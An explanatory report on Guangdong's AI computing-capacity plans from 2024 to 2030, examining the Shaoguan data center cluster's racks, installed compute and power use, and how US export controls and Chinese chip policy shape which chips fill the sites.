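# Computing capacity in Guangdong's AI plans: targets, the Shaoguan data centers, chips and compute vouchers

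## What Guangdong's plans promise, 2024 to 2030

Guangdong is a province on China's southern coast. Its capital is Guangzhou, and it also contains Shenzhen, where Huawei and Tencent have their headquarters. Since 2024 the provincial government has published numerical targets for the computing capacity available to AI developers and users there, and it subsidizes building and renting that capacity. The newest target, made public on 26 November 2026, is more than 2,500 EFLOPS by 2030, and the government will strive for 4,000. In June 2024 its target was more than 60 EFLOPS by 2027. The two targets are harder to compare than their shared unit suggests.

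### Units, racks and hubs

"Compute" is short for computing capacity. China's national action plan for compute infrastructure, *算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划* (2023), defines it broadly to include network transport and data storage as well as calculation. The plan distinguishes general-purpose compute, which runs on ordinary server processors, from intelligent compute, which runs on chips built for AI, and from supercomputing, which is used for scientific work.

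Guangdong's headline targets cover only calculation speed, measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. Multiplying two numbers with fractional parts is one such operation. One EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOPS. Chinese reports often use P, short for PFLOPS (10^15 FLOPS), so 1,000 P equal one EFLOPS.

A speed in FLOPS means little without the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP32 in 32. Shorter numbers are less precise, but chips process them faster, and AI training tolerates the imprecision. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a rated speed of about 0.07 P in FP32 and about 1 P in FP16, so a data center using H100s could report a total about fifteen times higher by switching from FP32 to FP16. At 1 P per chip, 4,000 EFLOPS would take four million H100s. These speeds are rated peaks, and real jobs reach only part of them.

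Chinese plans and company reports also count standard racks, which measure space and power for servers, regardless of the chips in them. The power per rack also varies. The operator Aofei Data had more than 86,000 standard racks and about 382 megawatts in operation at the end of June 2026, or about 4.4 kilowatts a rack, according to a Cailian Press report carried by 中金在线 as *广东半个月连发两份“十五五”规划* (2026). GDS, another operator, plans 14 to 18 kilowatts a rack for a new phase of its Shaoguan site.

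Shaoguan matters because of East Data West Computing, a national program that began in 2022. The program designated eight hubs and ten clusters for data centers. Most of the clusters are inland, where land and electricity cost less than around the coastal cities that generate the demand. Guangdong shares a hub with Hong Kong and Macao. The hub's only national cluster is at Shaoguan, in the hills of northern Guangdong, so the inland data centers and the coastal demand are in the same province.

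Moving machines away from users adds delay. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometers through glass fiber, and switches along the way add to the delay. This hardly matters for training a model, but it can matter for a self-driving car or a trading system, which is why the plans contain so many limits in milliseconds.

### Who writes the plans and who carries them out

The General Office of the provincial government issues the broad AI policies, including the measures of June 2024 and the action plan of April 2026. Two lower-level bodies, the Government Services and Data Administration and the Development and Reform Commission, issued the compute plan for 2026–2030, according to the financial news outlet Yicai's *广东：到2028年智算规模突破1000 EFlops（FP16），全省数据中心绿电使用占比超80%* (2026). The commission is the provincial arm of China's economic planning system. The data administration also writes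 the yearly task list for the province's digital program. The 2025 list had 50 tasks, according to Southcn's *Launching the "Robot+" action*.

The Department of Industry and Information Technology did not issue the new plan, and the numbers to 2030 come from the planners and the data officials. The department's work on compute is to recruit firms and organize projects. 广东省工业和信息化厅、广东省通信管理局's *关于组织开展算力强基揭榜行动的通知* (2025), which the department issued jointly with the Guangdong Communications Administration, the telecom regulator, invited companies and research bodies to take on listed technical problems, from managing AI capacity to cooling. The notice served both a national campaign and an earlier provincial compute program for 2024 and 2025, "Yue Suan" for short.

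Cities then write their own plans, with considerable freedom. Dongguan, a manufacturing city next to Shenzhen, set out its plan in July 2026 in 东莞市人民政府办公室's *东莞市加快建设“人工智能+”城市实施方案（2026—2030年）* (2026). Its overall goals cover companies, applications and revenue, including at least 800 firms by 2028 and an AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2030, but they include no compute figure. The plan calls for Dongguan to add computing infrastructure for its scientific facilities "as circumstances require".

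### The measures of June 2024

The Guangdong Provincial Government's *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets the first province-wide targets for computing capacity at more than 40 EFLOPS by 2025 and more than 60 by 2027, an increase of 50%. The target for the core AI industry rises from 300 billion to 440 billion yuan over the same period, or by 47%, so officials apparently expected capacity and business to grow at about the same rate.

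Three clauses set out how to meet the targets. Under Clause 8, officials are to speed up construction of data centers at the national hub and its nodes, which in practice includes Shaoguan, and strengthen smaller "edge" centers inside cities, near the people and machines that use them. They are also to work with companies to pool existing training capacity so that others can use it.

Clause 9 covers the pooling of computing capacity held by telecom operators, cloud companies and public platforms. They hold different kinds of capacity, and a user who needs one kind may not find it with the nearest supplier. The clause lists public platforms to build up, including the Guangzhou AI Public Compute Center and Peng Cheng Cloud Brain, a large AI system at a Shenzhen laboratory. It also includes a task to "explore" a scheduling platform that could move jobs between regions and between different types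 of chips. The deadline for efficient sharing and unified service is 2027, though the clause only calls for them to be "essentially" achieved by then.

Clause 10 promises optical network links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second and a delay of no more than 1 millisecond between important computing sites within a city. A signal could cross 200 kilometers of fiber in that time, so meeting the limit within a city depends on the equipment between the sites. The delay limit is the only one of these promises that an outsider could check with an instrument. The others give a date but use phrases such as "significantly improve" and "major increase".

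### The action plan of April 2026

The next document, the General Office's letter No. 50 of 2026, is mainly about using AI. On 22 April, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on its provisions for self-driving cars. According to the Hong Kong Trade Development Council's *Guangdong Unveils Action Plan for AI-Powered Development Across All Scenarios*, the plan covers 63 applications in seven areas, including scientific research and public well-being. It includes compute as support, alongside data and talent, and promises a provincial scheduling platform, a pool of intelligent compute and vouchers that refund part of a user's rental bill.

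All three concern access to capacity rather than its size. Guangdong proposed exploring the scheduling platform in 2024 and had committed to it by April 2026. The November compute plan still listed it as a task.

### The compute plan for 2026–2030

Other plans for the same five years preceded the compute plan. The province released its general economic plan on 28 April, as reported in Newsgd's *Guangdong officially releases 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, and the compute plan cites it as a basis. On 17 November, nine days before the compute plan, the General Office issued a plan for the digital economy. Its main target is to raise core digital industries to 18% of provincial output by 2030, according to 黄 (2026) in *从“数字广东”到“数智广东”，广东明确“十五五”跃迁路线*.

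Guangdong plans to raise its intelligent computing capacity above 1,000 EFLOPS (FP16) by 2028 and above 2,500 EFLOPS by 2030. It will also "strive to reach" 4,000 EFLOPS by 2030, according to the text reproduced in 网易's *广东：到2030年，广东全域智算规模力争达到4000 EFlops（FP16）* (2026). Most headlines used the 4,000 figure, which is 1,500 EFLOPS above the firm target.

The plan contains no baseline figure for capacity, either in the preamble or in the chapter on general requirements, so calculating how much the province must add by 2028 requires an official count from another source. The Cailian Press report on 中金在线 describes the goal as going "from 1,000 to 4,000", but the 1,000 is the 2028 target, not the capacity at the start of the period.

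The 2028 and 2030 figures use the same format, so they can be compared directly. Going from 1,000 to 2,500 in two years requires growth of 58% a year, and reaching 4,000 requires doubling every year. The general requirements also call for building "moderately ahead" of demand but not excessively so, which is a little hard to reconcile with doubling every year.

The plan assigns tasks by location. Shaoguan, which has its own target of 800 EFLOPS for 2030, is to take the large data centers and some of the coastal cities' real-time load. Guangzhou and Shenzhen are to have high-performance capacity close to users who need fast responses, such as factories and trading firms. Other places are included because of their electricity supply. Huizhou, east of Shenzhen, is to explore very large clusters with a direct line from a nuclear plant, and Yangjiang in the west has both offshore wind and nuclear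 power. According to the text in 东方财富网's *广东：鼓励算力中心优先使用国产算力芯片 提升国产化替代水平和应用规模* (2026), the province will explore gigawatt-scale AI facilities in both places, together with the power systems to supply them. As in 2024, "explore" does not commit anyone to a site, a budget or a date.

The plans set firmer targets for the network. Delay from Shaoguan to the province's main cities is to be within 5 milliseconds by 2030. A direct optical route from Shenzhen through Guangzhou to Shaoguan, more than 400 kilometers long, is to stay within 3 milliseconds. This must be a one-way figure, because light takes 2 milliseconds to cover 400 kilometers of ordinary fiber. The target is physically possible but tight, since it leaves only about 1 millisecond for all other delays on the line.

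The remaining tasks are meant to get the capacity used, and include linking the provincial platform to a national platform and to the cities, and experimenting with "compute banks" and "compute supermarkets". Data centers are only "encouraged" to give priority to Chinese chips. Another clause, which Yicai (第一财经) reported separately in *广东：按需有序开展词元经济，积极推动词元出海* (2026), promotes a "token economy", including sales abroad. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process and their operators charge for, so a company would buy a model's output by the token instead of renting machines by the hour.

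### Is 4,000 really 67 times 60?

Arithmetically, yes: 4,000 divided by 60 is 66.7. As a measure of how far the province has raised its ambition, the ratio is poor.

| Target year | Figure (EFLOPS) | What it counts | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | over 40 | all compute | none stated |
| 2027 | over 60 | all compute | none stated |
| 2028 | over 1,000 | intelligent compute | FP16 |
| 2030, firm | over 2,500 | intelligent compute | FP16 |
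| 2030, hoped for | 4,000 | intelligent compute | FP16 |

The biggest problem in comparing the 60 EFLOPS figure from 2024 with the later 4,000 is that the 2024 figure doesn't specify a number format. If officials counted in FP32 and all the capacity ran on chips like the H100, 60 EFLOPS would be about 900 in FP16, and the rise to 4,000 would be a little over fourfold. If they counted at 8 bits, where the same chips run twice as fast as in FP16, the 60 would become 30 and the rise would be 133-fold. Neither case is realistic, because part of the 60 EFLOPS would come from ordinary processors, for which the format makes far less difference. Still, the ratio depends too heavily on the unstated format to be a useful measure of growth.

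One of the two numbers also covers total compute, while the other covers only AI compute. The 4,000 figure is what the plan hopes to reach, and using the firm target of 2,500 instead lowers the ratio to about 42.

It is unclear whether the province's 2024 target of 60 EFLOPS was still meaningful by 2026. Guangzhou's draft measures on compute, *广州市推进算力基础设施高质量发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, set a target of more than 100 EFLOPS of intelligent compute by 2027. At the planned share of 65%, this implies a total of around 150, two and a half times the 2024 target for the entire province. Shaoguan's goal for 2027 is 250. Either the province set its target very low, or it counted in a format that yields smaller figures. The second explanation has some support, since about 900 in 2027 would lead quite smoothly to 1,000 in 2028. It remains a guess, and the Guangzhou draft doesn't state a format either. The 2028 and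 2030 figures are safer to compare because they use the same unit, format and kind of compute.

### What binds anyone

Chinese five-year plans often label targets as either binding or expected. The compute targets have neither label, and the text that sets them makes no office accountable if they are missed. Li Yun, an AI analyst, warned in an interview with Cailian Press that planning targets are not new orders or revenue for any firm.

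The strict language in Guangdong's plans is about energy. A clause published by the technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体) in *广东：实施存量数据中心优化行动，推动中小型低效数据中心改造为高效边缘算力中心* makes energy use and "overall benefit" a "rigid constraint" on a computing facility when officials review its admission, allocate resources to it, assess its operation and accept the finished project. That gives them a way to refuse a developer. Energy use is measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a site draws divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. By 2028 new large data centers are to stay below 1.2, meaning less than 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling and other overhead for every kilowatt-hour of computing. The clause sets no number for "overall benefit", so much depends on the officials who apply it.

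Guangdong plans for renewable and other clean electricity to supply more than 80% of the power used by data centers across the province by 2028. Guangzhou's draft sets a target of just over 20% for the city's intelligent computing centers in 2027. The two documents may define clean power differently, for example in whether they count purchased certificates. If the definitions are similar, Guangzhou would have one year to close a gap of about 60 percentage points.

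The clauses on building, pooling and scheduling compute, both in 2024 and in the new plan, do not require operators to check who is renting capacity, report large training runs or have models tested before they run. The word 安全 does appear around these plans, but it can mislead because it means both safety and security, as a translator's note to the English version of the 2024 measures explains. In the industry department's 2025 notice, it refers to monitoring and maintenance robots that keep data centers running. 凤凰网's *广东：鼓励算力中心优先使用国产算力芯片，提升国产化替代水平和应用规模* (2026), a summary of the new plan by the broadcaster Phoenix, lists "security" among the rigid constraints, but the items under that label are PUE, carbon emissions and overall benefit.

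Operators will have to report mostly energy data. The provincial platform will also monitor computing resources, and a system that assigns jobs across the province could in principle record who ran each one. The purposes stated in the text are more modest. They are to match supply with demand and to make compute cheaper and easier to get for small companies and research institutes.

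## What has been built: capacity counts, electricity use and site reports from Shaoguan

In October 2026 the data centers in Shaoguan held AI servers with a combined rated speed of about 51 EFLOPS. The provincial plan of November calls for 250 EFLOPS there by 2027, and the province hopes for more than 800 by 2030, as Phoenix reported. City officials also publish figures for racks, which describe how much the buildings could hold, and for orders, which describe how much customers have agreed to take. Electricity use is a check on all of these figures, because uninstalled servers draw no power.

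### Why Shaoguan

Shaoguan was once a center of heavy industry. Its economy ranked sixth among Guangdong's cities at its peak and fifteenth in 2025, according to a Cailian Press site report carried by 东方财富网 as *AI的风吹向粤北 大湾区唯一集群如何“织网”* (2026). In February 2022 four central bodies, including China's economic planning agency and its internet regulator, approved a national data center cluster in Shaoguan. Lao Yuting, a deputy general manager at the company that runs the city's first very large data center, attributed the choice to cheap electricity, available land and a policy under which richer places support poorer ones. The city has set aside 6,277 mu (about 420 hectares) in three separate areas, so that an internet company can run a service in one and keep a backup in another.

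Shaoguan has the lowest industrial electricity price in the province, but reports differ on how much cheaper it is than the Pearl River Delta, the industrial region around Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Xie Jinbao, deputy head of the city's development and reform bureau, put the gap at 0.11 yuan per kilowatt-hour in a Xinhua report of 3 September 2026, which the agency produced with help from its own AI system. Yicai reported on 12 June that Shaoguan's overall electricity costs were 40% below the Delta's and a quarter of those in Hong Kong and Macao. If a gap of 0.11 yuan equaled 40% of the Delta's price, that price would be less than 0.28 yuan, far below what factories pay. The 40% may include other charges.

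Xie also multiplied the 0.11 yuan by the hours in a year and by 60,000 servers to get savings in the hundreds of millions of yuan. This calculation leaves out how much power each server draws. If each draws 1 kilowatt, the saving is 58 million yuan a year. At 10 kilowatts, which is typical of a server with eight AI chips, it is 580 million. Xie's estimate therefore holds for AI servers but is too high for most ordinary ones.

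Shaoguan is also close enough for most work that needs a quick response. The one-way delay is 1.3 milliseconds to Guangzhou, 1.66 to Shenzhen and no more than 3 to Hong Kong, according to Xinhua's report of 16 September. The Guangzhou and Shenzhen figures apply between the operators' main transmission rooms, so a user's own connection adds to the delay. Both figures are already well below the 5 milliseconds the province wants for its main cities by 2030, and the Guangzhou figure meets the 3 milliseconds in Guangzhou's draft measures for 2027.

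In June 2026, work began on a new hollow-core fiber route between the three cities, which should cut the delay by another 30%. Light in hollow-core fiber travels through air, almost 50% faster than through glass, so changing the fiber could cut the delay by about 30% at most.

### The missed target of 2025

When the city unveiled the cluster at a conference in May 2022, vice mayor Luo Xiaoqin promised more than 50 billion yuan of investment by 2025. By then, the cluster was also supposed to have room for 500,000 racks holding 5 million servers, with a utilization rate of at least 80%, according to *Shaoguan data center cluster to bolster the development of digital industry* (2022). Companies including Huawei, Tencent and Inspur signed 30 projects worth about 120 billion yuan at the conference.

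By September 2026 Shaoguan had 170,000 racks, about a third of its target for 2025. If it reaches its goal of 300,000 by the end of 2026, it will still have 60% of that target. The shortfall in computing speed may be smaller, because the city set the target six months before ChatGPT appeared and assumed ten servers to a rack. Racks for AI hold fewer servers, but each does far more arithmetic.

Since December 2025, operators such as Chindata have been planning large data centers in Shaoguan, and Tencent and Alibaba have placed more of their computing there. Xie told Cailian Press that a data center is now usually ready to operate eight to ten months after the land is acquired.

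In August, officials counted 23 projects worth 111.6 billion yuan. Xinhua's report of 4 November gave an official count of 26 projects worth the same amount. Either the three newest projects added almost nothing to the total or nobody had updated it.

### How full are the racks?

The figure of 170,000 racks did not change between July and September. On 9 July Chen Shaorong, the city's Communist Party secretary, said another 150,000 were under construction, according to China News Service. Builders would have to finish 130,000 of those by the end of December to meet the goal of 300,000.

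Most of the finished space seems to have been empty or lightly used last summer. In Chinese statistics, a rack usually counts as 2.5 kilowatts, so 170,000 racks amount to 425 megawatts. The whole cluster's peak load, including cooling, was about 100 megawatts, less than a quarter of that.

A data center can be sold out before much of it is running, as at China Unicom's site. Internet and AI companies have contracted for all four of its custom buildings, but Unicom will hand these over between the third quarter of 2026 and early 2027. From the roof of a fifth building, the Cailian Press reporter saw three of the four still being fitted with electrical and mechanical equipment. The fifth building serves smaller customers, who had taken a little over 60% of it. Unicom expects the site to pass 20,000 P by the end of 2026. Its PUE is 1.248, slightly worse than the 1.2 that the province wants new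 large data centers to beat by 2028.

### Installed compute

Installed compute includes only servers already in racks. The press release *Hong Kong's computing 'guardian' Shaoguan extends data services to global markets* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) gives the earliest figure for mid-2026, and *韶关上架智能算力达5.1万P，建成6个万卡集群* (吴, 2026) gives the latest.

| Date in 2026 | Installed compute (P) | Source |
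|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 30,000 | Yangcheng Evening News |
| 9 July | 40,000 | Chen Shaorong, in China News Service |
| 16 September | over 45,000 | Xie Jinbao, in Xinhua |
| 25 October | 51,000 | 吴 |
| End of year, goal | over 100,000 | Yicai |
| End of year, goal | over 110,000 | Yangcheng Evening News |

Xie described the September figure as nine times that of 2025, which implies about 5,000 P in 2025. Growth has been fast, but it would have to be much faster to meet the year-end goal. Shaoguan added 11,000 P in the 108 days between 9 July and 25 October. To reach 100,000 P, it had to add 49,000 P in the remaining 67 days, about seven times the earlier daily rate. That is possible, since capacity is added in large blocks when customers switch on clusters, but it would take more than five blocks the size of the one that opened in July. Xinhua's account of an investment event on 3 November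 gives a new figure for orders but none for installed compute.

None of these totals comes with a number format, but the city probably counts in FP16, the format of the provincial targets. The July cluster has 11,520 chips, is rated at 9,000 P in FP16 and cost about 5.5 billion yuan, according to a Nanfang Daily report that Xinhua republished and the China News Service report. Adding it to the total at 9,000 P would account for nearly all of the rise from 30,000 P to 40,000 P. Six clusters of 10,000 such chips would come to about 47,000 P, close to the 51,000 P reported when the city had six clusters.

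### Orders and electricity

Customers' orders are much larger than the capacity now in operation. Officials reported orders of 3.1 gigawatts in August, 3.2 in September and 3.5 in November. They also give the growth as a multiple, which was 64 times in September. Dividing 3.2 gigawatts by 64 gives orders of only 50 megawatts a year earlier.

Some of the orders are firmer than others. The August total counted winning bids, while the later two counted signed orders. Tencent's orders were at different stages in a draft city plan from September, reported in 证券时报's *广东韶关：扩大算力基础设施规模 推动联通与腾讯尽快签约确定新增50MW算力规模*. GDS and Unicom had signed for 250 megawatts of Tencent's load and needed to install servers faster. China Telecom had won another 200 megawatts, at a site where construction had not started. Tencent had yet to sign for a further 50 megawatts.

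The cluster used 250 million kilowatt-hours from January to July 2026, more than in all of 2025. Over the 5,088 hours in those seven months, that is an average load of about 49 megawatts, or 1.6% of the orders reported in August and 1.4% of those reported in November. The peak of 100 megawatts is only about 3% of either total.

Hardly any of the contracted load was therefore running by the end of July. This doesn't show that the orders lack real demand behind them, because nearly all of them were less than a year old, a building takes most of a year to finish, and customers then fill it in stages. Contracted power is also a maximum that sites seldom reach. A gap this wide between contracted and running load would be much more worrying in 2028.

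Electricity use partly supports the official count of installed compute. Servers with Nvidia's H100 draw about 1.3 kilowatts per chip at full load, so 45,000 P of them would need around 60 megawatts, or a little over 70 with cooling. Less efficient chips would need more, and Shaoguan also has ordinary servers, so a peak of 100 megawatts is roughly what one would expect. That peak can't show whether the chips were doing useful work, because idle servers also draw power.

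The same ratio, about 2.2 kilowatts for each P, can be used to check the next claim. If Shaoguan reaches 100,000 P, its peak load should rise to about 220 megawatts, unless the new chips are much more efficient.

Power supply looks ample for now but less so for 2030. Xinhua reported the peak load as 7.7% of the transformer capacity built for the cluster, which implies a capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. That would cover the 250 EFLOPS planned for 2027, which would need roughly 560 megawatts, but not orders of 3.5 gigawatts. Officials also cite a local surplus of 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, but a constant load of 3.5 gigawatts would use 31 billion. The city is seeking approval for 2 gigawatts of solar panels on eroded limestone land. It also has an agreement with the nuclear company CGN to explore taking a stake in two reactors at Lufeng, on the coast, and buying their power long-term.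 The city can also import power because it lies on the lines that bring electricity from western China.

### Three rack totals for the same city

Officials have given several versions of the plans for Shaoguan. The September draft plan, excerpted in 证券时报's *广东韶关：打造支撑大湾区发展的“湾区算谷” 到2030年具备超75万PFLOPS智算装机能力*, was open for public comment and may have changed since.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Racks | Compute | For when |
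|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Draft city plan | 1 million | over 750,000 P | 2030 |
| 16 September | Xie Jinbao | 1.2 million | none given | 2030 |
| 3 November | Chen Shaorong | 1.69 million | none given | no year given |
| 26 November | Provincial plan | none given | over 800,000 P (FP16), hoped for | 2030 |

The two compute figures are fairly close, though the city's 750,000 P is the amount that could be installed and the province's figure is compute in place. The rack totals are harder to reconcile. Xie's figure is 20% above the one in the draft the city had published a week earlier. Chen's 1.69 million has no date, so it may describe everything the planned sites could eventually hold, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a 2030 target. The provincial figure is the newest and the only one with a number format.

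Cost is another reason for caution. At the price of the July cluster, about 610 million yuan per EFLOPS, going from 51 to 800 EFLOPS would cost around 460 billion yuan. The signed projects total 111.6 billion yuan. Yicai reported in June that existing orders should lead to 500 billion yuan of server purchases. The project total therefore apparently excludes most of the servers, which the tenants would have to buy. Reaching the 2030 figure would then depend on how much a few internet companies spend and whether they can get the chips.

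### How much does the whole province have?

Guangdong does not appear to have published a province-wide count of computing capacity for the end of 2025 or for 2026. The last clear count dates from July 2021, when about 310 data centers had a combined 16 EFLOPS, excluding supercomputers. That capacity was a sixth of the national total. Newsgd, which reported the figure, did not specify the number format.

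Other figures allow a rough check of the province's older targets of 40 EFLOPS by 2025 and 60 by 2027. Shenzhen's plan for 2024 and 2025, 深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划, set city targets of 14 EFLOPS of general-purpose compute in FP32, 25 of intelligent compute in FP16 and 2 of supercomputing in FP64, a slower and more precise format. These add up to 41, more than the whole province's target for 2025. The sum mixes number formats, but if the province calculated its total the same way and Shenzhen met its plan, Guangdong passed 40 on time. Shaoguan had about 5 EFLOPS in 2025, a small part of the total.

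The province has almost certainly passed 60 if the figure counts AI chips in FP16. Shaoguan alone had 51 in October 2026, and the other 9 would be about a third of what Shenzhen planned to have a year earlier. If the province meant FP32, it is unclear whether it has reached 60. Shaoguan's 51 would be only 3 or 4 at the H100's ratio between the two formats, and most of the total would have to come from ordinary processors.

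Other provinces do publish counts. Jiangsu, another rich coastal province, had 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, including 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent compute, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Guizhou, an inland province with its own hub, passed 150 EFLOPS in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's "digital valley" reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026). Guizhou's total was three times what Shaoguan had ten months later.

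China had 1.59 million PFLOPS of intelligent compute at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and 2.45 million by the end of July 2026, according to 叶's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026). Shaoguan's share was under 2%. Guangdong once had a sixth of the national total. The same share of the 2025 total would be about 265 EFLOPS, but the inland hubs have grown so much since 2021 that this estimate is unreliable.

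### Cheap power, few local firms

The Cailian Press reporter also found weaknesses in Shaoguan. The city has little supporting industry and far fewer skilled workers than Guangzhou or Shenzhen, and hiring from elsewhere raises wages. Its business is mostly the data centers themselves. The reporter wrote that selling compute is easy but that it is hard to keep the more valuable work on data and models in the city.

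The price of electricity is Shaoguan's other weak point, even though the city advertises it. Power there is cheap for Guangdong but more expensive than in the western clusters. A customer in Shenzhen may pay extra for a shorter network delay, but one in Beijing has no reason to. Lao Yuting said that using compute in Shaoguan costs about the same as in the west after compute vouchers are deducted, so the parity depends on a subsidy.

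In response, the city plans to build more infrastructure, including two independent power supplies for the sites and better network links. It also wants to attract makers of servers, liquid cooling, fiber and power equipment, and it promises showcase uses of AI in tourism, transport, medicine and farming. These plans address the thin local industry more directly than the shortage of talent, for which the reporter recorded no specific measure.

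Officials can point to 36 supplier and customer projects that the cluster has attracted. The growth of local manufacturers is weaker evidence of the cluster's effect. Kingboard, which makes laminates for circuit boards, expects output at its Shaoguan base to rise from nearly 3 billion yuan to more than 5 billion in 2026. But the base already makes a tenth of the group's output. Its manager also spoke of rising prices and customers anxious to secure supplies, which would help the business regardless of where the data centers were.

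Zheng Liyao, co-founder of the research firm Gaogong Zhisuan, said that planned capacity across the country is already large, but good compute that customers can use immediately, near their business, is scarce. This shortage favors Shaoguan if it can get finished buildings into service quickly.

### Processing data from Hong Kong, Macao and abroad

Since January 2026 Shaoguan has had national approval for a pilot in "inbound data processing". A client outside mainland China sends data to Shaoguan, where servers process it and return the results through the same channel. The Chinese name, 来数加工, echoes the term for the trade that made Guangdong's factories rich, which was processing foreign clients' materials and shipping the goods back out. None of the other nine national clusters has this approval.

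Before the pilot, a provincial task list for the "Digital Bay Area" assigned the data administration to explore an offshore data center in a designated zone, serving Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. The list also called for secure isolation and for computing methods that protect private data.

The main safeguard at Unicom's site is to keep foreign data apart from domestic systems, using physically separate rooms and a dedicated network line. By June the company had completed a test with medical data from Hong Kong. The commercial case depends on cheap power and a delay of no more than 3 milliseconds. The city hopes to reach clients in Singapore and elsewhere in Southeast Asia through a computing hub in Hong Kong.

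There is little evidence of actual business. In June an unnamed executive from a Hong Kong company told Yicai that the company had come to Shaoguan for good quality and steady supply. In September He Zhijian, a deputy general manager at the city's data investment company, told Xinhua that several firms from Hong Kong and Macao were already using the service, but he did not name them or give figures for revenue or data volume.

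## Which chips fill the data centers under US export controls

Meeting Guangdong's firm target of 2,500 EFLOPS by 2030 would take about 2.5 million Nvidia H200 chips or 3.2 million Huawei Ascend 910C chips. The province can't plan on H200s at present, because Nvidia has stopped shipping them to China and the Chinese government has held back most of those already sent. Every large system in Guangdong whose chip has been publicly named appears to use a Chinese design, but in Shaoguan those systems make up at most a third of installed capacity.

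### US controls since 2022

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Exporters need a license for any chip above a set level of performance, and for most of the time since then they were unlikely to get one. The main threshold, in force since 2023, is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. In FP16, the threshold is therefore 0.3 P, less than a third of the H100's speed. Nvidia designed the H20, which runs at about 0.15 P, for Chinese customers.

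The controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips and, since December 2024, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 as well. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump said approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which has the same rated speed as the H100 and more memory.

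The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, made this a rule in January. Under BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials judge each application separately. The exporter must show that the sale won't reduce the chip production capacity available to US customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product.

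In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" of chips, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that considers the sales dangerous. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under Chinese import licenses, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company was understood to have US permission for up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

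On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

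The figure of 600,000 chips is much higher than Nvidia's accounts suggest. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips, and Kessler's testimony suggests that large sales before July were unlikely. Nvidia may not have recorded the rest as sales, or the figure may be too high. If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong have a combined rated speed of about 600 EFLOPS, nearly twelve times Shaoguan's installed capacity in October.

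The newest US rule restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent Nvidia chips in other countries. BIS (2026) issued the interim final rule in November, and it took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Hong Kong or Macao, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, or about 750 H100s. Data centers already serving such customers above that level have 90 days to get a license. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

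Demand for computing capacity in Guangdong could rise. A Shenzhen company that loses access to the chips it rents in Malaysia may look for capacity at home, where it would compete with other companies for the same domestic chips.

### China's own limits on foreign chips

In late 2025 the Chinese government issued guidance that new data centers with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Regulators told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and said they would decide case by case on projects further along.

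The sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces, and they did not name the regulators. It could apply very widely, since most Chinese data centers have received some state money. The government does not appear to have published the text, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which Guangdong projects it covers.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a draft national plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a linked network of AI data centers. At least 80% of the core technology, including the chips, would have to come from Chinese suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). State telecom companies would run most of the sites. By November Beijing was also restricting H200 imports by private companies.

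Guangdong's own rules on chips are much milder than Beijing's, so any pressure on operators there to avoid Nvidia comes from Beijing. In its 2024 measures, the Guangdong Provincial Government focused on chips for home appliances, security cameras and medical devices. It asked for more high-performance servers in data centers but did not say whose chips they should contain. The November 2026 compute plan encourages the use of Chinese chips but sets no percentage.

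### Systems with known chips

Shenzhen switched on a cluster of more than 10,000 Ascend 910C chips in March 2026. The new part is rated at 11,000 P, and an earlier phase brings the total to 14,000 P, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026). This cluster doesn't count toward Shaoguan's total, though news stories sometimes mention it alongside the clusters there.

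In April Alibaba and China Telecom announced a system in Shaoguan with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips and plans for 100,000. China Telecom owns and operates it, according to Macao News' *China Telecom and Alibaba launch major AI data centre in Guangdong* (2026). The article gives no rated speed, so the capacity of the planned expansion is hard to estimate. 100,000 chips would provide about 15 EFLOPS at the H20's speed, or 78 EFLOPS at the 910C's.

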